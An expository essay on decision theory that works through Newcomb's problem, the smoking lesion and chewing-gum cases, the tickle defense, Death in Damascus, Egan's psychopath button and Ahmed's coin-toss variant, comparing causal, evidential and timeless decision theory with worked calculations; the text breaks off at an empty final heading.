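# Newcomb's problem, the absent-minded driver and related cases: where causal, evidential and timeless decision theory disagree

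## Newcomb's problem and the rules that answer it

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Its rival rules agree about most choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella or insure a house, provided they are applied to the same beliefs and preferences. They disagree when something other than the act's effects links the act to its outcome. For example, someone may have predicted the act, the act and the outcome may share a cause, or another person may be reasoning in the same way.

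Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value given that the agent does it. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a newer rule with a different view of what a choice determines. Newcomb's problem is the standard case for distinguishing these rules, and many of the later cases reuse parts of it.

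### The two boxes

An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He is right with probability p whichever choice she makes, and he can no longer change what is in the boxes. She knows all of this, and in this choice she cares only about money.

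| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, passed it on to the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party, which Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner brought it to a much larger audience in his July 1973 *Scientific American* column and received more than 650 pages of letters in response, which he gave to Nozick. Most of the first letter-writers favored taking one box. Gardner published Nozick's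 assessment of the letters in March 1974, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Nozick returned to the problem in a 1993 book (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

Nozick did not give a figure for the predictor's accuracy. His chooser has "enormous confidence" in the prediction and thinks it almost certainly right; later writers added the probability p to make the arithmetic possible. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the agent to randomize, for example by tossing a coin. A policy is a plan that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every situation the agent can tell apart. Newcomb's chooser faces only one such situation, so her possible policies are to take one box, take both, or randomize between the two, and Nozick's rule removes most of the appeal of randomizing.

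### The case for two boxes, and what it assumes

The million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Either way, the second box adds $1,000, and nothing the agent does now will change what is in the boxes. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it gives a better outcome in every state of the world considered.

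The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues for taking both boxes with an example in which the agent has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is in them. They have agreed on a secret signal by which the friend will tell her which choice will leave her better off. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice before she gets it, and it is hard to see why she should wait for the signal, or why it should matter whether the friend exists. Nozick made a similar argument in reply to a physicist who had written to Gardner that the box might, like an electron in the two-slit experiment, be in no definite condition until somebody opens it. Nozick replied that the far side of the box could be made transparent and someone could stare into it for a week beforehand. That doesn't seem to change the decision.

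Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort; if she is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too; so she had better not study. Everyone can see that something is off here, and it takes two more notions to say what. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 to 1. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes (numbers for how much the agent wants each of them), weighted by her credence in each. Let the student's credence in passing be 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. In the textbook's example, studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without study 5, and failing without study −2. Then:

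- studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

Not studying gives the better outcome in each column but has the lower expected value overall, because the act changes the probability of each column. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts.

The two older theories disagree about the sense in which the states must be independent of the act. One might require that the act leave the agent's credence in each state unchanged. The table of boxes fails that test, as the student's table does, because a full box is much more likely given that the agent one-boxes. A table whose states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" passes it. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and $0 if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, so neither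 act dominates. Alternatively, one might require only that the act have no causal influence on the states. The original table passes that test, and the dominance argument holds.

Nozick tells Gardner's readers that he had formulated the first requirement in his essay and then rejected it. He thought the test should be whether an act affects which state obtains, not merely whether it changes our estimate of which one does.

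### The evidential calculation

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of the evidential rule. The expected value of an act A is a sum over its possible outcomes O:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

Here u(O) is the utility of the outcome, and P(O | A) is the agent's credence in the outcome conditional on the act, that is, her credence in both together divided by her credence in the act. The formula doesn't mention causes, which many regard as a merit because probability is much better understood than causation.

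Let utility be proportional to dollars. Then:

- V(one box) = p × 1,000,000
- V(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

If the predictor is right 95% of the time, an evidential agent values one-boxing at 950,000 and two-boxing at 51,000. For a predictor with accuracy p, the two values are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. The agent takes one box if p is higher than this and both if it is lower.

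Let a be the agent's credence that the box is full if she one-boxes, and b her credence that it is full if she two-boxes. On these credences, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever a − b is greater than 0.001, because an extra 0.1% chance of a million dollars is worth the thousand she gives up. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is therefore enough, as long as her choice still carries that much information once she has taken account of everything else she knows about herself. So it does little to help to object, as some of Gardner's correspondents did, that physics forbids such an accurate predictor.

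The threshold depends on how she values money. If her utility is proportional to the square root of the sum, it rises to about 0.508. If she owes $1,000 tomorrow and has no use for a dollar more, even under the evidential rule she should take both boxes for any p below 1, because that guarantees she can pay the debt. The political scientist William Riker suggested to Gardner that such differences might fully explain why people choose differently. Nozick replied that two people who disagree about the boxes may make all the same choices among ordinary gambles, and that their utilities would be measured from those choices.

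### The causal calculation

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker took the first step towards a causal formula in a letter to his colleague David Lewis on May 21, 1972, soon after coming across Nozick's puzzle. He wrote that the problem lay in the conditional credences, and proposed replacing P(S | A) with the credence that *if the agent were to do A, S would come about* (Stalnaker 1980, *Letter to David Lewis*). He argued that deliberation compares what will happen if one acts with what would happen if one did something else. An act can be evidence for a desirable state without helping to produce it, and he thought it foolish to count such evidence as a reason to perform the act.

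The evidential and causal rules use different kinds of supposition. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an earlier version of the textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a historical example. If we suppose that Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, since we know that he never did. If we suppose instead that Germany *had* had them, we imagine him using them and perhaps winning the war. The evidential rule uses the first kind of supposition, in which we keep what we know and explain it. The causal rule uses the second, in which we keep the world as it was up to that point and let events follow from the change.

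Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked Stalnaker's idea out in print in 1978, and drew the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory in these terms. Lewis's own version followed in 1981 and does without the conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets it beside its relatives. Lewis divides the possibilities into what he calls dependency hypotheses. Each of these, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. Which K is true is out of her hands. So she weights each by her plain credence in it, not conditional on any act, and asks what the act would be worth under it:

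U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A)

If the act's effects are uncertain even given K, then u(K & A) is itself an average over those effects.

For the student this changes nothing. Provided that the whole gap between 0.9 and 0.2 is the work of studying, her one dependency hypothesis is that studying gives her a 90% chance and idleness a 20% chance, and the same 0.1 and −0.6 come out. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses worth distinguishing, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Let q be the agent's credence that it is full. Then:

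- U(one box) = q × 1,000,000
- U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The difference is exactly $1,000 for every value of q, so the predictor's reliability, which only helps to determine q, doesn't affect it. The shape of the utility curve doesn't affect which choice ranks higher, as long as more money is better than less.

The two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought she hoped to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them. Suppose that p is 0.95 and she is already certain that she will take both boxes. Then her q is 0.05, and her causal values are 50,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both. Stalnaker remarks that after choosing she should be willing to bet that the million isn't there. But she denies that she could have had it by choosing differently. The obvious retort is that one-boxers go home richer,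 and whether that proves anything is a long debate of its own.

The theories still disagree when the predictor is perfect. With p = 1, the evidential values are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and some people find one-boxing irresistible here because those are the only possible outcomes left. The causal agent still gets her extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, because the prediction comes before her choice and isn't caused by it.

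If the choice did produce it, she would change her mind. Stalnaker explicitly assumes that there is no backwards causation. Some letter-writers wondered whether such a good predictor might be a reason to drop that assumption, and Newcomb had a variant of the problem for them. The predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in the opaque box, and the agent receives the million only if the number is prime. He writes a prime if and only if he expects her to one-box. Surely her choice can't make a number prime. Nozick thought someone who believes in backwards causation could accept this, because on that view the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, not whether that number is prime.

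The timing of the forecast also matters. Several correspondents said that if the forecast came after they had begun to think about the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box. Some hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute, though Nozick observed that they underestimated the predictor. Settling on one box is sound causal reasoning here, because an agent's policy can still influence a forecast that has not been made. If the predictor has a 95% chance of detecting whichever policy the agent adopts, the causal formula values the policy of taking one box at 950,000 and the policy of taking both at 51,000. A causal theorist can therefore grant that it is rational to make oneself into a one-boxer ahead of time, while insisting that taking only one box is a mistake once the boxes are in place. These claims are uncomfortable to hold together, but they don't contradict each other,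 because they concern choices made at different times, when the agent can influence different things.

### Information that bypasses the effects

The timeless rule, which Yudkowsky sets out in *Timeless Decision Theory*, is to choose as if one were setting the output of one's own computation everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. An agent who follows this rule in Newcomb's problem takes only one box.

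As for the two older rules, their formulas show just where they come apart. Jeffrey's rule lets the agent average over any division of the possibilities she likes, so she may use Lewis's dependency hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(K & A)

This formula differs from the causal one in a single term. The evidential agent weights each hypothesis by her credence in it given the act, while the causal agent uses her unconditional credence. If the act gives her no evidence about which hypothesis is true, the weights are equal, so both formulas give the act the same value whatever the payoffs. This is why the two theories agree about carrying an umbrella or buying insurance. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential weight on "the box is full" is p for one act and 1 − p for the other, while the causal weight is q for both.

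Lewis called the evidential agent's policy in such cases "managing the news". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in each of them an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not promote. An evidential theorist would object that "inferior" assumes the answer. But both sides can agree that the act is evidence of something that affects the payoff and that the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, a forecast creates this link. A gene that causes both a habit and a disease could create it without a predictor.

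## Cases where the act is only a symptom of the outcome

Suppose smoking is harmless, yet smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people because a lesion causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. A woman who would enjoy smoking knows all of this, but she doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke? *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, credits this smoking lesion problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. The lesion is a common cause of both the act and the outcome, so they are correlated although neither causes the other.

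In an invented population of 900 people, a fifth have the lesion, and 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of the rest. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, and so cancer | 162 | 18 |
| No lesion, and so no cancer | 72 | 648 |

Of the 234 smokers, 162 have the lesion, or about 69%. Of the 666 abstainers, 18 have it, or about 2.7%. Let smoking be worth 1,000 to the woman, and let cancer cost her 1,000,000. If she treats herself as a random member of this population, her evidential values are:

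- V(smoke) = 1,000 − 0.692 × 1,000,000 = −691,000
- V(abstain) = −0.027 × 1,000,000 = −27,000

A naive evidential agent therefore abstains. A causal agent uses her plain credence q that she has the lesion:

- U(smoke) = 1,000 − q × 1,000,000
- U(abstain) = −q × 1,000,000

She smokes, whatever q is. With q at 0.2, the values are −199,000 for smoking and −200,000 for not smoking. Most people agree with her, which makes the case awkward for EDT. The evidentialist can at least point to the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, but here the same rule has her give up a pleasure to avoid evidence of an illness she either has or doesn't have.

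The pattern goes back to Nozick's 1969 essay. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), recounts Nozick's example of someone who is deciding whether to go to graduate school and may have inherited a gene that causes both a taste for academic life and a horrible disease in middle age. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) uses King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic rulers often do such things and often lose their thrones, but it is their sneaky and ignoble bearing that provokes the revolts. Sending for the woman would be a sign that Solomon lacks charisma, but it would not help cause a revolt.

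Yudkowsky prefers a version with chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and people tend to let what they know about the world override the terms of a puzzle. A first study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of everyone else. A second study turns up a gene, CGTA, and these death rates:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
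| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

The two studies can't describe quite the same population, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but this doesn't affect the argument. Gum protects people with the gene and people without it. Chewers die more often only because most of them carry the gene. Suppose half of all people carry the gene, and 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers chew gum. A causal agent who starts from the population rate puts her chance of dying at 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't. A naive evidential agent first revises her credence that she has the gene to 0.9 if she chews and 0.1 if she doesn't. She then puts her chance of dying at 81% if she chews and 20% if she doesn't, so she refuses gum even though it would protect her.

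### The tickle defense

Evidentialists can reply by keeping Jeffrey's formula and disputing the numbers that go into it. The figures of 69% and 2.7% are right for an onlooker who knows only whether a stranger smokes, but the woman knows more because she can feel whether she wants a cigarette.

Suppose that everyone with the lesion has the urge to smoke, and so do 80 of the 720 people without it. Of the people with the urge, 90% give in to it, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else smokes. These assumptions reproduce the table of 900 exactly. Now look only at the 260 people who have the urge:

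- 180 of all 260 have the lesion, or 69%
- 162 of the 234 who smoke have it, or 69%
- 18 of the 26 who abstain have it, or 69%

The urge to smoke is evidence of the lesion, and once the woman has noticed the urge, abstaining does not make the lesion any less likely. The urge T "screens off" the act from the lesion: P(lesion | smoke & T) = P(lesion | T). Jeffrey's formula then gives about −691,000 for smoking and −692,000 for abstaining, so the evidential agent also smokes. Philosophers call the urge a "tickle" and the argument the tickle defense.

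The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s into a general claim about common causes. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), he held that a common cause can influence what an agent does only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows them completely, learning whether the cause is present would tell her nothing more about what she will do, and her act is no further evidence of the cause. Eells thought the naive evidentialist goes wrong by inferring from the common cause that the outcome depends on the act.

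The tickle defense also supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a conclusion many evidentialists don't want. If Eells is right, whatever the predictor has detected in the chooser must also work through her beliefs and desires, so the same reasoning applies. Eells accepted this conclusion. Yudkowsky remarks that two-boxing was the prevailing view among decision theorists at the time, so they counted the result in the defense's favor. He would like an evidential rule that recommends both chewing the gum and taking one box, but an agent needs a reason to use the tickle defense in one problem and not the other.

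The screening also has to be almost perfect. If one more of the 80 healthy people with the urge in the population of 900 abstained, so that 71 of them smoked instead of 72, the chance of the lesion given the urge would be 162 in 233 (69.5%) for a smoker and 18 in 27 (66.7%) for an abstainer. That difference of nearly three percentage points would make the evidential agent abstain. Even a tenth of a point would be enough, because cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good. So to smoke, she has to be very confident that whatever makes some people resist the urge has nothing to do with the lesion.

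The agent may also be bad at reading her own motives. Eells replied that she can reach a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about herself, and then decide again. He called this the metatickle defense. Yudkowsky objects that she may have to revise her credences about her own choice sharply from one round to the next, and that the process may never settle.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in a 2014 book, thinks the defense's success would show only that an agent who can sense the urge isn't in the kind of smoking lesion problem that could decide between the theories. Neal agrees. A proper test needs a common cause that doesn't produce an urge the agent can sense.

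### A lesion that changes how people decide

The obvious candidate is a lesion that affects the decision rule. Neal imagines that everyone once believed, falsely, that smoking and cancer were correlated without either causing the other. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some people smoked while others refrained. Researchers later found that the correlation was real, and a randomised trial showed that smoking wasn't the cause. Interviewers found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in beliefs or desires. The only explanation left is that the lesion inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, by which they choose to smoke. Because everyone has the same urge, an evidential agent who notices it learns nothing about whether they have the lesion, and so seems bound to abstain.

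Ahmed and Eells both thought that a lesion couldn't cause smoking by influencing which decision rule people use. In the passage Neal quotes, Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do, so the lesion must influence them in some other way. Neal grants this for the case Ahmed had in mind, but in Neal's own story everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that a rational agent uses the correct rule whether or not she has a lesion. Neal answers that this works only if nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem is good evidence that people do, whichever side is right.

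Neal seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. A test case can be unlikely as long as it is coherent, and his is coherent. He concedes that it is rather implausible, though not much more so than the usual lesion case.

Neal thinks one should smoke in this case. He asks whether, if you noticed that people whose decisions strike you as sensible get cancer more often than people whose decisions strike you as foolish, you would try to avoid cancer by doing something you regard as foolish. He also asks whether the woman should pay a small sum to find out if she has the lesion, when the knowledge has no other use to her. A causal agent won't pay, because she will smoke either way. An evidential agent, Neal says, would apparently pay for the test and then smoke whatever the result, because once she knows the result, smoking is no longer evidence about whether she has the lesion. He considers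 this clearly irrational.

The argument has a gap, because whether the evidential agent makes the embarrassing purchase depends on how common the lesion is among people who buy the test. If it is as rare among buyers as among abstainers, at 2.7%, then paying a fee c and smoking afterwards is worth −26,000 − c, which beats abstaining for any fee below 1,000. If buyers have the lesion at the general rate of 20%, the same plan is worth −199,000 − c, and the evidential agent abstains without taking the test.

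Ahmed has a reply even where the agent does pay. John Pollock had used a similar test against one-boxers: if you would take both boxes after learning which version of a predictive gene you carry, whichever version it is, you should take both without paying $500 to find out. Ahmed answered that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before it. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no practical difference, because her causal knowledge is the same, is assuming that EDT is false.

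### From the lesion to the predictor

Neal wants to lead one-boxers by small steps from smoking to taking both boxes. He starts with the lesion that affects desire, moves to the one that affects the decision rule, and then introduces what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. In this problem the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, by sampling the population in advance and estimating the share q who would take one box. If q is above a half, the predictor puts the million in every participant's opaque box. The participants know that q is either R or 1 − R, say 80% or 20%, but not which.

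If a participant thinks both values equally likely and regards herself as typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority. Bayes' rule gives:

P(full | she takes one box) = (0.5 × R) / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

With R at 0.8, one-boxing has an evidential value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Yet everyone in a given population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population. One-boxers expect more money than two-boxers do only because each person takes her own choice as a sign of what most people do. Neal thinks it is clear that each person should take both boxes.

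His last step is the ordinary Newcomb problem, with a predictor who uses statistics about categories of people. Suppose that four-fifths of the population belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the remaining fifth to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. He is then right about 77% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, far above the 50.05% at which the evidential and causal rules begin to disagree. He needs only a survey to do this, though it has to deceive people, because he must observe them while they believe they are already playing the real game.

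If the participant knew her category and how the predictor treats it, however, that knowledge would screen off her choice from the contents of the box, just as the urge screens off smoking from the lesion. Neal shows that the link between choice and contents can survive if she is ignorant of the categories. He then argues that she would take both boxes if she knew every causal connection between her choice and the forecast. Since that holds for each possible set of connections, she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real.

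### Where a critic can get off

Nozick anticipated this kind of argument. He asked one-boxers what difference between the cases justified following dominance in only one of them, but he also warned against using a clear case to force a decision in an unclear one. Neal's argument is open to objection at several points.

An evidentialist who relies on the tickle defense can accept that it doesn't cover the lesion that affects the decision rule. She smokes when an urge has already given her the evidence that smoking would provide, and abstains when she has no such evidence beforehand. This answers Neal's question of how she can treat the two lesions differently, and it commits her to one-boxing in both of his Newcomb problems. But she has to give up smoking in a case where many people will feel that it is still harmless fun.

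Another evidentialist response is to refuse to smoke. Neal knows of nobody who thinks one should abstain in the usual problem, but *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close by arguing for the evidential answer in the medical version of Solomon's problem. It describes two buttons and a perfect predictor, who says that everyone who presses A has a gene for living to 100 and everyone who presses B has a gene for dying of cancer at about 40. Most of us would press A, and pay to do so, although we can't change our genes. On this view a medical study is a weaker predictor, whose force depends on how accurately it describes its subjects and how closely they resemble the agent. If they acted without knowing about the gene and she knows about it, their statistics may be weak evidence about her. This is a good reason for caution about real studies, but it doesn't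 apply to a problem that stipulates that the correlation holds for people who reason as she does.

A timeless theorist wants to smoke in the lesion problem and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky argues that even a causal agent should recognize a difference between such cases. She has reason to commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made, but never to commit to avoiding gum, because no resolution could change her genes. The timeless rule fits this difference because a predictor forecasts the output of the agent's computation, while a lesion or gene does not.

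Neal may not welcome the result of applying this test to his series. In the impersonal problem, a participant has no causal reason to commit in advance to taking one box, unless she might be in the sample. She also has no such reason when the predictor works from birthplace, height and schooling, unless his examination detects the commitment itself. By that standard, Neal's realistic predictor belongs with the chewing-gum case, and a timeless theorist could take both boxes from him and still one-box elsewhere. Her answer would depend on why the statistics work. If enough people in the sample run the same computation as she does, its output helped determine what the predictor put in the box. In the impersonal problem she should then take one box, provided the chance that these people tip the majority is above one in a thousand. If the sampled people resemble her only in their schooling or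 diet, she should take both.

Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees, but he treats near-perfect prediction as a separate problem. He argues that a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and Neal thinks even someone who follows causal decision theory should then take one box.

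## Cases where choosing an act makes it look worse

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows causal decision theory takes both boxes whatever she expects herself to do. In some other problems, the theory's ranking of her options changes with what she expects to choose, and an act looks worse the surer she is that she will do it.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper. A traveler in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted which city she will be in and written it in his appointment book, and he must go to that city. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. She dies if she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, and survives otherwise.

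Suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time whichever city she chooses. Suppose also that survival is worth 1,000 to her, death is worth 0, and making the journey subtracts 16 from either value.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 984 | −16 |

Let x be her credence that she will flee. Her credence that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x, and the causal values are:

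- U(stay) = 1,000 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 100 + 800x
- U(flee) = 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 16 = 884 − 800x

The surer she is that she will flee, the less fleeing is worth, and the same goes for staying. If she is certain she will stay, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 884. If she is certain she will flee, fleeing is worth 84 and staying 900. If x is her credence that she will flee, the two values are equal when 1,600x = 784, so x = 0.49 and each option is worth 492.

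A causal agent who changed her mind after every recalculation would never finish deliberating. *Death in Damascus*, an article on LessWrong, describes this as an infinite loop and compares the problem with that of an absent-minded driver looking for a stable policy at a motorway exit. An evidential agent stays, because staying gives her a 10% chance of survival, for an expected value of 100, while fleeing gives her the same chance but costs her the fare, for an expected value of 84.

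### The psychopath button

The traveler in Death in Damascus is in a terrible position anyway, and the two cities are nearly alike, so the case is easy to dismiss. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a case in which one answer seems much better than the other. A woman can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she would much rather live among psychopaths than die, and she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

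Let refraining be worth 0, pressing 10 if she isn't a psychopath, and pressing −90 if she is. Suppose her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.91 given that she presses and 0.01 given that she refrains. If y is her credence that she will press, her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.01 + 0.9y, and so:

U(press) = 10 − 100 × (0.01 + 0.9y) = 9 − 90y

Someone who doesn't expect to press such a button has a y close to 0, so pressing is worth about 9 to her. Pressing can't turn her into a psychopath, so a causal agent who calculates this value once and acts on it will press. But once she is certain that she will press, pressing is worth −81. Egan offered the case as a counterexample to CDT because pressing seems plainly foolish. An evidential agent values pressing at −81 from the start and doesn't press.

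### How a causal agent might make up her mind

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test called ratifiability to bring his evidential theory closer to causal verdicts. He proposed that an agent should choose the act with the highest evidential value, measured by the credences she expects to have once she has decided rather than her present ones. In the causal version of the test, she supposes for each act in turn that she is certain to choose it, revises her credences accordingly, and asks whether the act still has the highest causal value. If it does, the act is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, a woman who is certain she will take one box thinks the million is probably there, but also that taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more, so only two-boxing passes.

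In the Damascus case, neither city passes the test. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, by Saira Khan, Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was the right result. It is harder to accept in the button case, where neither act passes either. A woman who is certain she will refrain values pressing at 9. The test treats the two acts as equally defective, although she would forgo 9 by refraining and expects to lose 81 by pressing.

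Brian Skyrms turned the back-and-forth into a gradual process, known as deliberation dynamics. The agent calculates the value of each act, moves her credence about what she will do some way towards the better one, and calculates again. In the simplest version the speed of the movement is proportional to the difference in value. Suppose the traveler begins with a credence of 0.1 in fleeing:

| Credence in fleeing | U(stay) | U(flee) |
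|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 180 | 804 |
| 0.30 | 340 | 644 |
| 0.45 | 460 | 524 |
| 0.49 | 492 | 492 |

If she had started with a credence above 0.49, staying would have looked better and her credence would have fallen back to 0.49. The woman at the button likewise settles at a credence of 0.1 in pressing, where pressing is worth 0. In Newcomb's problem, the same causal process ends with the agent certain of taking both boxes. Skyrms's deliberator can choose only from the plain acts, so she ends up undecided in the two unstable cases.

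*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes the philosopher James Joyce's argument for deliberating further instead of acting on the first calculation. The agent believes that she maximizes causal expected value, so when she finds that fleeing looks better, she learns that she is more likely to flee than she had thought. This is evidence about where Death is. If she acted at once, she would be ignoring relevant information that was freely available to her. On this view, a causal agent who rushes to press Egan's button applies the right rule but uses the wrong credences.

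Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both build on Skyrms's model, but they disagree about what CDT implies once the agent's credences have settled. Arntzenius, as Levinstein and Soares read him, thinks that CDT then determines only what the agent should believe. On this view, the traveler should be 49% confident that she will flee and the woman should be 10% confident that she will press, but CDT does not settle which act is rational. Joyce thinks that all acts to which the agent still gives some credence are permissible, and that the agent may choose among them by an arbitrary tie-breaker.

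William Harper had proposed a stricter rule in 1986, that only the mixture matching the final credences is permissible. On his view, the traveler should flee with probability 0.49, as if she had become a chance device. One advantage of the mixture over the plain acts is that it is ratifiable, meaning that a traveler who knows she will use it has no reason to prefer anything else.

These views improve on the hasty causal agent, but they don't fully solve Egan's button case. Harper's rule has the woman press one time in ten, and Joyce's permits pressing. At her final credence, pressing and refraining are tied, but if her tie-breaker favors pressing, she gets very bad news about herself. Levinstein and Soares think Joyce's approach comes close to the right answer here, but they are less happy with it in the Damascus case, where it permits an agent facing an infallible Death to pay for the trip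 to Aleppo, knowing that she will die there.

The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have credences about her own choice while she is still making it. If he is right, the deliberation dynamics can't start. The instability would remain, because she can still ask what she would believe about Death if she had settled on Aleppo.

### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) makes the journey free and gives the traveler a third option. For a small fee, say 1, a merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. She survives one time in ten if she picks a city herself and half the time if she buys the toss. An evidential agent values either city at 100 and the toss at 499 after the fee, and would pay up to 400 for it.

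A causal agent won't pay even 1. Let d be her credence that Death is in Damascus:

- U(Aleppo) = 1,000d
- U(Damascus) = 1,000 × (1 − d)
- U(toss) = 500d + 500 × (1 − d) − 1 = 499

The values of the two cities add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is always worth 500 or more. The toss is worth their average, 500, minus the fee, so it can't be the best option at any credence d. More deliberation doesn't help, because it can only change d. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a staunch defender of CDT would refuse the coin in practice.

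*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, accepts this calculation and defends the refusal. Lu first replies that a traveler who can randomize in her head or toss her own coin has no reason to pay a merchant. That is true if Death can't foresee the result, but Ahmed stipulates that Death can forecast any choice she makes without the merchant's coin.

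Lu thinks the stipulation itself is suspect, because it is unclear how Death could know what the traveler will do. He can't extrapolate from her past, because she has never been in such a situation before. If he simulates her deliberation instead, he only gets as far as the point where she is evenly balanced between the cities, and what she does next will seem random even to her. But it may seem random to her without being random. If a quirk of her brain breaks the tie, an observer with a good enough copy of her brain can reproduce the quirk. Levinstein and Soares call this sort of mental tie-breaker "pseudo-random".

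Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of the shots he faces, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot but leaves her with a small scar. The first goalkeeper reads her movements as she runs up. She should use the gadget, as CDT recommends, because her movements then no longer reveal where the shot will go. The second goalkeeper decides which way to dive when she steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would give her only a scar in this case, and that people who want to buy Ahmed's coin are confusing it with the first case.

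But if the second goalkeeper really does stop 99% of the shots that players take without the gadget, and only half of those they take with it, anyone who would buy the coin will want the gadget too. The comparison therefore seems to restate the disagreement. Lu admits that causal agents will fare badly against Death, but answers that rationality only requires doing as well as possible in one's situation, and that Death has put them in a bad one.

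### Deliberation by an evidential agent

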